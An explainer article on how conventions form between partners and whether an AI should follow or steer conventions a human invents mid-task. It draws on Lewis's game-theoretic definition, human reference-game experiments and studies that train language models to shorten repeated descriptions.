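# Should an AI partner adopt the conventions a human invents mid-task?

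## What is a convention, and what counts as inventing one mid-task?

A convention is a regular way of acting or speaking that works because each partner expects the other to keep to it, even though another way could have worked. Driving on the right is an example. Most conventions are older than the people who use them, but people who work together also invent new ones as they go. Two movers settle on a grunt that means "lift", and two flatmates settle into a routine of who cooks and who washes up without discussing it anymore. When a person invents a convention partway through a task with an AI, the AI can follow by matching it, or steer by acting or speaking in a way that moves the person to a different one.

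Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded a small example in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, a study that paired people with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in an online matching task. In some pairs, the person saw twelve pictures of baskets in a set order and described them by text chat so that the model could put its own copies in the same order. Each pair did this four times, with a new order each time.

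One basket was a rabbit facing the viewer. A person first described it as a rabbit basket looking into the camera, and GPT-5.2 asked whether it had little feet and a pink nose. In the second round the person mentioned its red eyes, and the model asked about the feet again. By the fourth round the person had settled on "the front facing rabbit with feet", which adopted the model's word "feet" and dropped the eyes. GPT-5.2 then confirmed it as the front-facing rabbit with red eyes and little feet.

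The model could have repeated the person's phrase. Zeng and colleagues note that this basket was so distinctive that most of the checking was unnecessary, so the extra words added nothing. Deciding whether to repeat the phrase is harder if the short name could fit two baskets, or if the partners are nurses whose ward already has a fixed term for the item.

### Lewis's definition

Philosophers mostly start from David Lewis's *Convention* (1969), which bases its account on coordination problems. These are situations in which people's interests largely agree, each person's best choice depends on what the others choose, and the choices can fit together in more than one stable way. In one of Lewis's examples, the telephone system in his hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, used to cut off local calls after three minutes. To restore the call, one person had to ring back while the other waited. Residents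 came to expect the original caller to ring back, though leaving it to the person called, or to whoever came first in the alphabet, would have worked almost as well.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives Lewis's fuller definition. Take a regularity R in how the members of a group behave in some recurring situation. R is a convention if, every time the situation comes up:

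1. all the members conform to R;
2. each of them expects the others to do so;
3. their preferences about the possible combinations of actions are roughly the same;
4. everyone wants all to conform to R, given that at least all but one do;
5. everyone would want all to conform to some rival regularity R′, given that at least all but one did, where nobody can conform to both at once.

The fifth condition makes a convention arbitrary, since something else could have served the same purpose. Lewis also requires common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the conditions hold, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Psychologists who study conversation use a related idea, common ground, which is what partners both know and know they share. Some philosophers think the common-knowledge requirement is too strong, and Lewis himself eventually allowed occasional exceptions to the regularity.

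A convention doesn't require a large group or a long history. Lewis borrows David Hume's example of two people rowing a boat who fall into a rhythm without discussing it. He counts this as a convention, though he grants that it is peculiar because it holds between two people for a few minutes and neither could easily describe it.

### Two conventions with different payoffs

Suppose a person and an AI play many rounds of a task, and in every round each player uses either the convention the person has invented or the standard one. Each cell lists the AI's points for the round, then the person's.

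| | Person uses own convention | Person uses standard convention |
|---|---|---|
| AI uses the person's convention | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
| AI uses the standard convention | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

Both matches are stable. If the AI and the person both use the person's convention, whichever one switches alone drops from 6 points to 0. If both use the standard convention, the drop is from 10 to 0. Game theorists call each match a strict Nash equilibrium because either player would do worse by switching alone. So the pair can stay at 6 indefinitely, although both would gain 4 points a round by switching together, because whoever switches first earns nothing until the other follows.

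The 6-point arrangement can be a convention even though a better one is available. Lewis writes that the alternatives need only be good enough that everyone will do their part if the others do, and one of his own tables has three meeting places worth 1.5, 1.2 and 1 to both people. But a mismatch must leave people worse off. In Rousseau's stag hunt, a hunter who goes after hares eats the same meal whatever the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Seumas Miller's argument that hare hunting therefore fails Lewis's definition, because the hare hunter has no reason to want others to hunt hares. The person's convention in the table meets this requirement, since it earns nothing unless the AI uses it too.

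If both 10s are changed to 6s, the game becomes the textbook case in which two friends want to meet for dinner and do not care which of two restaurants they meet at. Both matches are still stable, but an AI that steers loses points during the switch and gains none afterwards, so it should follow. With the original numbers, steering can gain points, and whether the gain is worth the lost rounds depends on how many rounds remain and on the person's adaptability, meaning the probability that a partner switches to a convention the other has shown. An AI that does not know the person's adaptability can probe, departing briefly from the person's convention to learn whether the person will switch. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) uses both kinds of payoff for this reason, with all conventions worth the same in some cooperation tasks and some conventions clearly worth more in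 others.

The payoffs also affect how sure the AI needs to be about what the person will do next. Suppose the AI assigns probability *p* to the person using their own convention. Matching that convention earns 6*p* on average and using the standard one earns 10(1 − *p*), so for that single round matching is better only if *p* is above 0.625. With equal payoffs the threshold is 0.5. Lewis makes the same point with more extreme numbers, including a table in which a player needs more than 90% confidence before choosing one of the options.

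Giving both partners the same score in every cell of the table is a simplification, because people sometimes like their own way of doing things for its own sake. Lewis mentions someone who prefers the language of their ancestors to the language of their conquerors. For somebody like that, the person's score of 10 in the bottom-right cell is too high.

### Names, signals and divisions of labour

A partner can invent at least three kinds of thing, and they ask different things of the AI.

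The simplest convention is a name. The speaker knows which item is meant and says a word, and the listener acts on it. *Convention for One* (2026), a philosophical note on conventions that individuals form with themselves, describes the underlying game, in which a sender sees the state of the world, a receiver sees only the sender's signal, and both score if the receiver's act fits the state. Any signal can stand for any state as long as both players use the same pairing. If the AI does not know what a new name refers to, it can usually tell that somebody has said something, and it can ask what the name means.

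A signal carried by an action works the same way but is much easier to miss. The Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a block-placing game on a two-by-two grid. Bob moves a red block, Alice moves a blue one, and only Bob can see the pattern they have to build. After many games, they have settled on a convention in which Bob first puts the red block horizontally opposite the place where the blue one belongs. A red block at top right means Alice should put hers at top left. Bob later moves the red block to its correct place. A newcomer playing as Alice would see a misplaced block and then a correction.

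A division of labour assigns different jobs to different people. In Lewis's example, four campers searching for firewood keep covering the same ground, so they agree that one will always go north, one east, one south and one west. Sriraman and colleagues imagine a new chef in a professional kitchen, who can follow the way the cooks already share the work or propose a new allocation, hoping the cooks can adapt.

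The payoff table also covers this last kind, in which the partners succeed by doing different things, because matching in the table means keeping to the same rule. Lewis thought the distinction between doing the same thing and doing different things was spurious. "One rings back and the other waits" describes two different actions, but "each rings back if and only if they placed the call" describes a single rule that both people keep. The rule does have to settle who does what. Two cooks who agree that one chops while the other fries, but haven't settled which is which, may both reach for the knife.

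### Pacts, standards, instructions and habits

An improvised convention is a convention that one or both partners create during the task, without agreeing on it beforehand. Several related things are easy to confuse with it.

A conceptual pact is a temporary agreement between two particular partners on how to refer to something. It is an improvised convention for naming, and the rabbit with feet was an attempt to form one. Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Zeng and colleagues reserve "convention" for meanings that a whole language community knows. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) does the same, and describes a pact as something the pair can renegotiate and a convention as more durable. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) calls a pair's private shorthand a convention too. Lewis's definition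 covers both uses.

A standard convention is already shared by a wider group, such as a profession's fixed phrases. The AI may already know it from training, whereas it can learn an improvised convention only from this partner. Standard conventions are also often harder to change, because more people have to adjust their expectations.

If the person types "call this one the rabbit from now on", the AI has an explicit instruction and does not have to infer a rule from behaviour. Lewis treats agreement as an especially effective way of producing the expectations that coordination needs, so an instruction can certainly start a convention. But the instruction is also a reason to comply in itself. Lewis observes that someone who feels bound by a strong promise may keep it whatever the others do, which leaves no coordination problem to solve, and a command can work in much the same way. His campers'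 arrangement begins as an agreement and becomes a convention over the years, as the promises fade and replacements arrive who never made them.

A habit is a regularity that does not depend on what the partner expects. A cook who always hums while frying does not expect a response, and an AI would be wrong to treat the humming as a signal. But convention seems to be a vague category with border cases, as *Convention for One* accepts. It gives the example of a man who writes "CER" for cereal in his own shopping lists, and argues that this is already a convention between his earlier and later selves. If he writes it in a list he shares with an AI, he has brought a private code into joint work, perhaps without noticing.

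The first use of a new word does not yet make a convention, because one use is not a regularity and the partner cannot yet expect it. Lewis explains how conventions begin by appealing to precedent. People tend to repeat what worked last time, and expect each other to. But a single precedent can be ambiguous. Suppose you phone me, the line drops, and you ring back. Tomorrow I phone you and the line drops again. The precedent could mean that you ring back, or that the original caller does, which this time is me. An AI that has seen its partner do something once faces the same ambiguity, and what it does next helps decide whether a convention forms and which one.

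### Three settings for experiments

Much of the evidence comes from a few simple games.

In a repeated reference game, a director describes an item and a matcher has to pick it out, usually over several rounds with the same items. The classic items are tangrams, abstract figures made of geometric pieces, which have no agreed names, so the players must invent some. Jones and colleagues ran a version with people and GPT-5 in which both partners saw a grid of ten tangrams and swapped roles every turn for 50 turns, so that each figure came up five times. After each turn, both learned which figure the director had meant and which one the matcher had chosen. A typical human description was "the ice skater". Human pairs tend to shorten their descriptions as they go. Wang and colleagues give the example of an amber-orange dinosaur that the players end up calling just "the dinosaur".

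Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players in which players see everyone's cards except their own. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI, sets out the rules. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and the team tries to build one stack per colour, from 1 to 5. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint names a colour or a number and points out all the matching cards in one teammate's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and a discard returns one. A perfect score is 25, and three wrong plays end the game.

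Because hints are scarce, players give them extra meaning. *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (2020) mentions the convention that a hint should, where possible, point to a card that is ready to play. Under that convention, "this card is a 2" means "play it", but a partner who takes the hint literally may not play the card. Plays and discards can carry messages too, and *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) describes how hard it is to tell whether a player is sending such a message, just wants the points, or has made a mistake.

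Hanabi also has a well-developed standard, the H-Group conventions, which players use on the site hanab.live. For *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) collected more than 147,000 games played under these conventions. They describe them as techniques that players mix according to their strength, so the standard leaves room for variety.

AI researchers use a simplified version of the cooking video game Overcooked. Two players share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They carry onions to a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and take it to a serving counter. Both earn the same reward for each soup delivered. They usually cannot talk. Their conventions are mostly about who fetches and who serves, and which way to walk around the counter to avoid blocking each other.

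Research on such games often uses a few terms. Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself. Cross-play means testing it with partners it did not train with. Zero-shot coordination is cooperation between separately trained agents meeting for the first time, and Dizdarević and colleagues specify that these agents were trained with the same method. Ad hoc teamwork is cooperation with any partner, including a person, that the agent has not trained or planned with.

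Self-play and cross-play scores can differ greatly. Suppose two agents in the 6-and-10 game have learned the person's convention and a third has learned the standard one. In self-play they score 6, 6 and 10, an average of about 7.3. When they are paired with one another, the first two still score 6 together, but the third, which had the best self-play score, gets 0 with either of them, so the average across the three pairings is 2.

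## How do people create conventions while they work together?

When people can talk, they create conventions mostly through short exchanges about whether a description is good enough. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) had eight pairs of Stanford students play an ordering game like the one with the baskets, using twelve tangrams. The partners sat on either side of an opaque screen, talked as much as they liked and played six rounds.

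One director first said that a figure "looks like a person who's ice skating", with two arms sticking out in front. In the second round the director called it "the person ice skating that has two arms", and by the fourth, "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, with most of the drop between the first two rounds. They also went from 3.7 turns per figure to about one. The shorter descriptions still worked, since pairs misplaced only 2% of the figures over the whole experiment.

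### Proposing a name and accepting it

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs treat a description as a proposal that the partner has to accept before the pair moves on. The matcher can accept by saying "okay" or by letting the conversation continue. If she can't accept it, one of them changes the description. The director may correct his own slip, such as saying left for right, or either of them may expand the description. When one matcher answered "the rabbit" with a doubtful "uh", the director added that it was asleep, with its ears and head pointing down.

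The matcher can also replace the director's description. One director described a person carrying something that looked like an upside-down hat. The matcher asked if he meant the guy pointing to the left. He agreed, and used her phrase in the next round. So the name a pair settles on can come from either partner. In the basket task, one person similarly adopted the word "feet" from GPT-5.2.

Most of this negotiation soon disappeared. Matchers asked for more description on 36% of placements in the first round and 3% in the last. The simplest exchange, in which the director named the figure and the matcher accepted at once, rose from 18% to 84%.

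Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs attribute the pattern to partners minimising their joint effort. A director may knowingly offer a poor description, because the matcher can say what is missing faster than the director can think of a perfect one. The same principle helps explain which descriptions survive. Partners shortened the description of an angel flying away with two arms to "the angel", because agreeing on one idea takes fewer steps than agreeing on several. In the first round, directors described 42% of the figures both by what they resembled and by their geometric parts. By the sixth, 77% of their references used the resemblance alone.

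A rival explanation is that directors say only enough to distinguish a figure from the others still unplaced. That would also make descriptions shorter towards the end of a round, and they were. In the first round, they shrank by 4.6 words with each position filled, compared with 0.4 words in the sixth. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that the decline should have stayed the same if only the number of remaining figures mattered. But descriptions were already much shorter by the sixth round, so there were far fewer words to cut. As a share of the average description, the decline fell from about 11% per position to 5%, which still supports their argument, but less strongly.

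An "okay" doesn't prove that the matcher has understood. Partners look only for understanding "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", and Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that a listener is under pressure to accept a description, because rejecting it implies that the speaker chose it badly or that the listener is slow. Directors seem to have allowed for this, since they often checked again after the matcher accepted a description in the first round.

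### A pact between two people

Partners may keep using a name they have settled on after they no longer need it. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark (1996) in which speakers first referred to a shoe among other kinds of object, where "the shoe" was enough. When the other objects were also shoes, speakers switched to something like "the pennyloafer". Many kept saying "the pennyloafer" when the original objects came back, although "the shoe" would have been enough.

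Brennan and Clark proposed that the partners had formed a conceptual pact. But a speaker who had got used to saying "pennyloafer" would behave the same way, so researchers need to give the speaker a new partner to tell a pact from a habit.

In a tangram game run by Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), a new listener who had heard none of the earlier descriptions took over after six rounds. Hawkins and colleagues report that speakers went back to long descriptions and then shortened them again with the new listener. If they had been speaking out of habit, they would have used the short names with the new listener from the start. Misunderstandings stayed rare throughout, at about 2.3%.

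Metzing and Brennan (2003) studied listeners in *When conceptual pacts are broken*. Each participant worked with a speaker who was secretly part of the research team, and the two settled on names for objects, such as "the shiny cylinder". Then either this speaker or a different one referred to the same object, using either the agreed name or a new name, "the silver pipe".

Listeners found and touched the object equally fast whether the original speaker or a newcomer used the old name. When the name changed to "the silver pipe", they were slower to look at the object if the original speaker said it than if a newcomer did. Metzing and Brennan conclude that listeners expect a partner to stick to an agreed name unless the change signals a difference in meaning. If someone who has been saying "cylinder" switches to "pipe", they may mean another object. An AI that varied its wording for style would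 probably cause the same hesitation.

### Bananas and scorpions

All these people had English to start from, and most had time to get used to a partner. *Instantaneous Conventions* (Misyak, Noguchi and Chater, 2016) removed both. In its computer game, two players looked at three boxes from opposite sides. Each box held a banana or a scorpion, and the players wanted to open as many boxes with bananas as possible while avoiding the scorpions. Only one player, the sender, could see inside. The sender could put one or two plain white tokens on the boxes, and the other player, the receiver, then put an ax on each box to open.

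Shadows on the ground showed how many bananas and scorpions there were, but not which boxes they were in. In half of the rounds, a wall hid the shadows from the receiver. The sender could always see the shadows and could also see the wall.

Twenty-two students at the University of Warwick each played 64 rounds, half as sender and half as receiver, with a new anonymous partner drawn at random every time. The number of tokens, bananas and axes varied between one and two. After each round, both players saw what was in the boxes the receiver had opened.

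The obvious signal is a token on a banana. With one token and one banana, senders used it at least 95% of the time. With two tokens and two bananas, they marked both bananas 98% of the time. In other rounds, senders had one token and receivers had two axes to find two bananas. Marking a banana would guarantee the receiver one banana and leave an even chance of finding the other. Senders instead marked the scorpion in 91% of these rounds, which let the receiver open the other two boxes and get both bananas.

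The table gives the share of rounds in which senders marked the scorpion. Every scene contained two bananas and one scorpion.

| Scene | Experiment 1: live partners | Experiment 2: no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Two tokens, two axes, count visible to both | 2% | 0% |
| One token, two axes, count visible to both | 91% | 56% |
| One token, two axes, wall hides the count | 48% | 23% |
| One token, one ax, count visible to both | 32% | 38% |

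The wall matters because a receiver who doesn't know the count can't tell whether a single token marks the only banana or the only scorpion. The wall cut scorpion-marking from 91% to 48%, even though senders knew the count either way, so they were taking into account what the receiver could see. They did so imperfectly, since nearly half the time they still sent a signal that the receiver had no good way to read.

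With a single ax, the pair can get only one banana, so marking a banana is enough. Senders marked the scorpion in 32% of these rounds. These choices may not have been mistakes, because both unmarked boxes held bananas and a receiver who understood the signal would still have found one.

Misyak and colleagues call the process joint inference. Each player works out which meaning would be most sensible given what both of them can see and do, and relies on the other to reach the same answer. Gradual learning explains the results poorly, because marking the scorpion was already the most common choice in the first round where it helped, and it did not become significantly more common later. Learning from past rounds what a token usually marks would also have led players to the wrong meaning in these scenes, since in most others it marked a banana.

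In their second experiment, sixteen students placed tokens, sixteen others interpreted them on a different day, and nobody found out whether a signal had worked. Senders still marked the scorpion in 56% of the critical rounds. Receivers opened both unmarked boxes in 45% of those rounds and treated the token as marking a banana in 33%. At those rates, a sender and a receiver paired at random would agree on the meaning only about 39% of the time. So people can invent the signal by reasoning alone, but they can't count on a stranger to read it. Misyak and colleagues suggest that interaction strengthens such signals, although they did not design the two experiments to measure its effect.

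Under Lewis's definition, a signal is not yet a convention the first time it is used. But the players already shared a way of working out signals, so they had similar expectations without any precedent.

People don't always stay this flexible. In *The spontaneous creation of systems of conventions*, a study using a similar game, different groups saw different kinds of scene early on. Each group developed a system of signals that suited its early scenes and kept using it in new scenes where it fitted poorly, like a pair stuck at 6 points in the 6-and-10 game.

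### Beliefs about one partner and about everyone

A person needs to adapt to a partner without assuming that the next one will talk the same way. Hawkins and colleagues built a model of this called CHAI, short for Continual Hierarchical Adaptation through Inference. It treats the meanings a partner gives to words as something to estimate from evidence, and it has two levels. One holds beliefs about this particular partner's meanings, written φ for partner *k*. The other holds beliefs about what people in general tend to mean, written Θ. After observing some behaviour *D* from the partner, the person updates both levels together by Bayes' rule:

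P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | φₖ) × P(φₖ | Θ) × P(Θ)

The first term on the right is how likely the partner's behaviour would be if they used those meanings. The second is how common those meanings would be, given a view of people in general. The third is how plausible that general view was to begin with.

What a listener expects from a new partner depends on what they believe about the wider community. Suppose a listener hears "skater", which could refer to figure A or figure B, and thinks two kinds of community are equally likely. In one, 80% of people use "skater" for A, and in the other 30% do. For this listener, the chance that a new partner uses it for A is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55.

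The partner now says "skater", and feedback shows that they meant A. Suppose people for whom "skater" means A would say it for A 90% of the time, and people for whom it means B would do so 10% of the time. The listener's belief that this partner uses the word for A becomes

(0.55 × 0.9) / (0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.1) = 0.92.

The belief about people in general also changes, but less. The partner's action had a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 in the first kind of community and 0.34 in the second. The probability that the community is of the first kind therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.34) = 0.685. The chance that "skater" means A for a stranger is now 0.685 × 0.8 + 0.315 × 0.3 = 0.64.

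If the same partner uses the word for A again, the listener's belief that this partner means A by it rises to 0.99. The belief that a stranger would mean A reaches only 0.66, and it stays below 0.67 however often the partner repeats the word. If a second person uses the word for A instead, the belief about a stranger rises to 0.71. A listener who reasons like this can adopt a partner's odd usage quickly and still speak normally to everybody else.

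People in groups seem to generalise in roughly this way. Hawkins and colleagues cite an experiment by Nicolas Fay and colleagues (2010), in which groups of eight played a drawing game in pairs until everyone had played with everyone else. After the first few changes of partner, people more or less started afresh. With later partners, their first drawings became more like the ones they had settled on before. There were only four groups, so this is weak evidence of exactly how fast the change happens.

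The model also explains why descriptions get shorter. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' simulations, a speaker is 55% confident that each of two words means the target to the listener. One word therefore has a 45% chance of pointing to the wrong object. If the speaker uses both, there is about a 20% chance that both point to the wrong object and a 30% chance that both point to the right one. Otherwise, the words contradict each other and the listener learns nothing. The longer description is worth the effort because the model penalizes misleading the listener far more than telling them nothing. Each success makes the speaker more confident in both words, until one is enough. Over 1,000 simulated pairs, the average description fell from about 1.5 words to about one.

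If the listener picks the wrong object, the listener learns what the speaker meant by the word, while the speaker learns how the listener understood it. Each then has a reason to adopt the other's usage, so they may misunderstand each other again. The simulated agents give more weight to recent rounds, so early mistakes matter less over time and later choices decide which convention the pair settles on. Hawkins and colleagues don't consider pairs in which one partner should adapt more because of a difference in status or ability, which could well be the case with a person and an AI.

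### Names and gestures for block towers

*Gesturing Toward Abstraction* (Maeda, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied people building things together, a broader kind of teamwork than picking out a picture. In the online experiment, an instructor saw two towers made of domino-shaped blocks and typed instructions to a builder, who placed the blocks on a grid. The same three towers reappeared in different pairings over twelve trials. The builder couldn't write back, but the instructor could watch the blocks being placed.

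Early instructions described individual blocks, for example two blocks side by side, one space from the left. By the last round, an instructor might write "upside down U" or "long L". References to single blocks fell from 7.3 per trial to 3.6, and references to whole towers rose from 0.6 to 1.1. Accuracy, on a scale where 1 is a perfect copy, rose from 0.88 to 0.98. Different pairs' vocabularies also diverged over time, as expected if each pair was making its own conventions.

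These figures cover 49 pairs (98 people). Maeda and colleagues recruited 73 pairs but excluded 24 that built too inaccurately or reported confusion or weak English. Excluding them makes the language easier to analyse, but it also removes many of the pairs who failed to coordinate, so the results describe how successful pairs create conventions.

In the second experiment, 40 people worked in pairs in a laboratory, with partners in separate rooms wearing augmented-reality headsets. The instructor saw a virtual tower and recorded a message with voice and hand movements. The builder played the message back, saw the instructor's hands as a 3D overlay, and built the tower from real LEGO blocks. The instructor then received a photo of the result. Three towers, shaped like a C, an L and roughly a tree, appeared four times each, in a new position and orientation each time.

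The success rate rose from 74% in the first round to 98% in the last. Instructors introduced names in a pattern similar to the one Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs saw. In the first round, they usually explained the blocks and named the whole structure only near the end of the message. In later rounds, they opened with the name. At first, 19 of the 20 builders put blocks on the grid one by one, but by the last round 11 were assembling the whole tower before setting it down.

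Two of the towers were shaped like letters, so naming them took little invention, although some pairs called the C an "alligator" or "crocodile". The tree is a better test of whether people invent names. Instructors called it a "T" 36 times, a "cross" 21 times and a "tree" only 4 times.

Instructors used their hands to trace or hold the shape of a tower while introducing its name, and later they often used the name alone. But the share of time they spent on such gestures did not change significantly. The clearest change in gesture was that once a tower had a name, instructors increasingly gave its new position in both words and gestures, which drew attention to the one thing that differed from last time.

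When describing where to place a single block, eight of the 20 instructors gradually shifted to vague phrases like "this way" plus a gesture, while four shifted to speech alone. An AI helping with assembly would have to learn how its particular partner gives instructions. Maeda and colleagues recommend that it also learn the names people give to groups of steps as they start using them, and begin its own instructions with those names.

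### Is partner modelling necessary?

Some psychologists think much of convention formation requires no reasoning about the partner. Priming may be enough, since a word someone has just heard or said comes to mind more easily the next time. In Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod's interactive alignment account, priming spreads from sounds and grammar up to shared meanings. Another simple explanation is reinforcement, in which people become more likely to use a word after it succeeds and less likely after it fails. In simulations, groups of agents using such rules can settle on a shared word without modeling who they are talking to.

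Hawkins and colleagues raise several problems with priming as an explanation. Priming explains why partners repeat a description, but not why they shorten it, since a long description should prime another long one. They also point to an experiment by Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer (1966), in which the listener could not speak and the speaker learned only whether each choice was right. Speakers shortened their descriptions when the listener did well and kept them long when the listener kept making errors. The listener said nothing that could have primed them. The builders in Maeda and colleagues' online study couldn't reply either, but their instructors' messages still became shorter.

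A reinforcement rule explains the feedback results better, because it favors names that have succeeded, but it has a problem when the partner changes. If "the ice skater" has worked five times, a speaker with one running tally should say it to the next listener too, and Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's speakers didn't. Keeping a separate tally for each partner would fix this. It would also account for the hesitation over "the silver pipe", which Metzing and Brennan attribute to a memory of the name that includes a cue to the partner. Such a memory need not involve any reasoning about what the partner believes. Their other result, that listeners responded to the old name equally fast when a stranger used it, is what ordinary priming predicts.

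Separate tallies don't help explain why people marked the scorpion. In the first round with one token and two bananas, they had no successful precedent for marking it, and in the second experiment they never received feedback that could reinforce the choice. The effect of the wall is also hard to explain unless people are somewhat sensitive to what the receiver can see. But the partners were anonymous and changed every round, so the experiment is evidence that people reason about a receiver's situation, but it can't show that they keep a model of a particular person.

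Hawkins and colleagues think both accounts could be true. Their model describes what a speaker should infer from the evidence, and priming could be part of how the brain does this with little effort. In the later signalling game, groups carried their habits into scenes where they didn't fit, which suggests that people often rely on the less effortful process once a convention is working.

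## Can a language model be trained to form conventions with a person?

Developers can train a model to form conventions with a person, but the method with the best evidence works only for names the model comes up with itself. Without such training, a model may keep its descriptions long, as GPT-5.2 did with the rabbit basket.

In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, to be the speaker in repeated reference games. They first had a speaker model and a listener model play 500 games with each other. Each game used four photographs, and each photograph was the target five times.

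On each turn, the speaker model received the photographs, the target and the history of the game, and produced four candidate descriptions. The listener model guessed the target separately from each one. The program then added one of the four, chosen at random, to the history and moved on to the next target.

To turn this into training data, Vaduguru and colleagues took the shortest description that had led to a correct guess. They paired it with every description that was longer or had led to a wrong guess. Training on these pairs makes the speaker more likely to produce the preferred description and less likely to produce the other.

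Suppose all four photographs show dogs by the sea, and the speaker has already described the target as "brown dog leaping over a wave". When that photograph comes up again, the speaker produces these candidates:

| | Description | Words | Listener's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | brown dog leaping over a wave near the shore | 9 | right |
| B | dog leaping over a wave | 5 | right |
| C | wave dog | 2 | right |
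| D | dog | 1 | wrong |

C is the shortest description that works, so the turn gives three preference pairs. C is preferred to A and B because they are longer, and to D because D failed.

"Wave dog" might have failed the first time, since all four photographs have waves. B would then have been the shortest description that succeeded, and the pairs would have been B over A, B over C and B over D. So the same rule can favour fuller descriptions early in a game and shorter ones later, although it never compares a description with the one from the previous round. Shorter descriptions come to be preferred because the listener model can use the history too.

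After training, the model's weights stay fixed, and it adapts to a person only by reading the history of their game. With a new partner, the history is empty, so it has no earlier names to shorten.

Vaduguru and colleagues stress that they needed no recordings of people forming conventions, but they did use some human writing. They trained the listener model on captions people wrote for photographs, and they had to train the tangram models on human descriptions because the speaker couldn't describe the figures distinctly at first.

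### Why the training needs both success and cost

Vaduguru and colleagues also trained speakers to care only about success or only about cost, which they measured in words. The four dog descriptions would give these pairs:

| Training objective | Preference pairs |
|---|---|
| Success and cost | C over A, C over B, C over D |
| Success only | A over D, B over D, C over D |
| Cost only | D over A, D over B, D over C, C over A, C over B, B over A |

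The success-only pairs don't train the speaker to prefer "wave dog" to the nine-word description. In the experiments, speakers trained only on these pairs were more accurate than those trained on both, but their messages grew 7% longer over a game. These speakers mostly repeated whole messages that had worked before.

When training only penalizes message length, "dog" scores higher than every other message even though it fails. Speakers trained this way wrote short messages, but GPT-5-mini, the listener in this test, did little better than chance with photographs.

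The combined objective resembles Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's idea that partners minimise their joint effort. But it counts only the speaker's words, and a short phrase can take a listener a long time to work out. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026), researchers estimated where a person would look while searching for the described item and turned those estimates into rewards. They found this produced much better-judged descriptions than rewarding the outcome of the game alone.

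### Results with human listeners

About 60 people played with photographs and another 60 with tangrams. Each person played one game with the model trained on success and message length, and one with a comparison model. Over a game with photographs, the trained model's messages became 41% shorter while listeners' success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%.

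People also responded faster by the fourth repetition, by 52% with photographs and 35% with tangrams. Some of this must come from getting used to the images. But when each image appeared for the last time, listeners were faster with this model than with the success-only model or a version of Gemma without this training, which suggests that the short names themselves helped.

People didn't seem to notice the benefit with photographs. When Vaduguru and colleagues asked them which model was easier and quicker to understand, the answers showed no clear preference. With tangrams, however, people preferred the trained model to the basic one.

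Nine of 30 human speakers kept introducing new wording for the same photographs, and six of 12 did so for tangrams. Listeners took longer to respond to these speakers than to those who settled on a name.

The size of the gain depends on the model. When Vaduguru and colleagues applied the method to Pixtral, another open model, its messages became only 13% shorter in a test with an AI listener. They also warn that rewarding brevity outside such games might lead a model to persuade someone to buy a product by leaving out important information.

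### Learning from television scripts

Conversations between people already contain many examples of names getting shorter. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, collected such examples from 2,000 television scripts. They used a program to link mentions of the same thing, then looked for cases where a later mention was shorter. In an episode of *Frasier*, for example, the title character talks about "the Seattle Christmas parade" and later calls it "the parade".

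Hua and colleagues made 11,106 pairs that train the model to prefer the short phrase when something comes up again, and 10,135 that train it to prefer the full phrase at the first mention. Without the second set, the model might learn to use "the parade" with people who have no idea which parade is meant. The researchers also trained the model to put a special marker before a repeated mention, so that it has to determine whether the thing has come up before.

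The researchers trained two small open models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and tested them in a reference game without pictures. The players see four everyday words, and the speaker must describe one without using any of the four. One description of a dustpan was "the flat, rectangular thing with the handle that you sweep into". Each word was the target six times, and GPT-4o-mini was the listener.

The trained Gemma's messages shrank by 26%, from 42.1 characters in the first round to 31.0 in the sixth, and the trained Llama's shrank by 14%, from 48.4 to 41.6. The original versions often wrote longer messages as the game went on. Both trained models increasingly reused their earlier words, and their accuracy rose to nearly that of the originals. Since the training data contained no reference games, these results are good evidence that the models learned something fairly general.

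People did much better, getting down to an average of 17.3 characters. But that average excludes the 35.5% of human speakers who kept changing their wording, some of whom seem to have thought the rules required it. Because it covers only people who formed conventions, it is a sensible target for training but doesn't represent the average player.

The models also completed 481 answers in conversations about official documents. In one, a user asks how big "our official registered dealer sign" has to be, and a concise answer would call it "your sign". GPT-4o compared the answers of each trained model with those of its original version and judged which used shorter expressions for things already mentioned. The trained Llama won 135 times and lost 46, and the trained Gemma won 121 times and lost 45. About 60% of the comparisons were ties.

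Hua and colleagues also compared the models with the human who had originally answered. In the cases the judge could decide, the trained Llama was at least as concise as the human 75.3% of the time, up from 66.0%, and the trained Gemma 79.1% of the time, up from 71.9%. The judge looked only at length, so this test doesn't measure whether the user would have understood the message.

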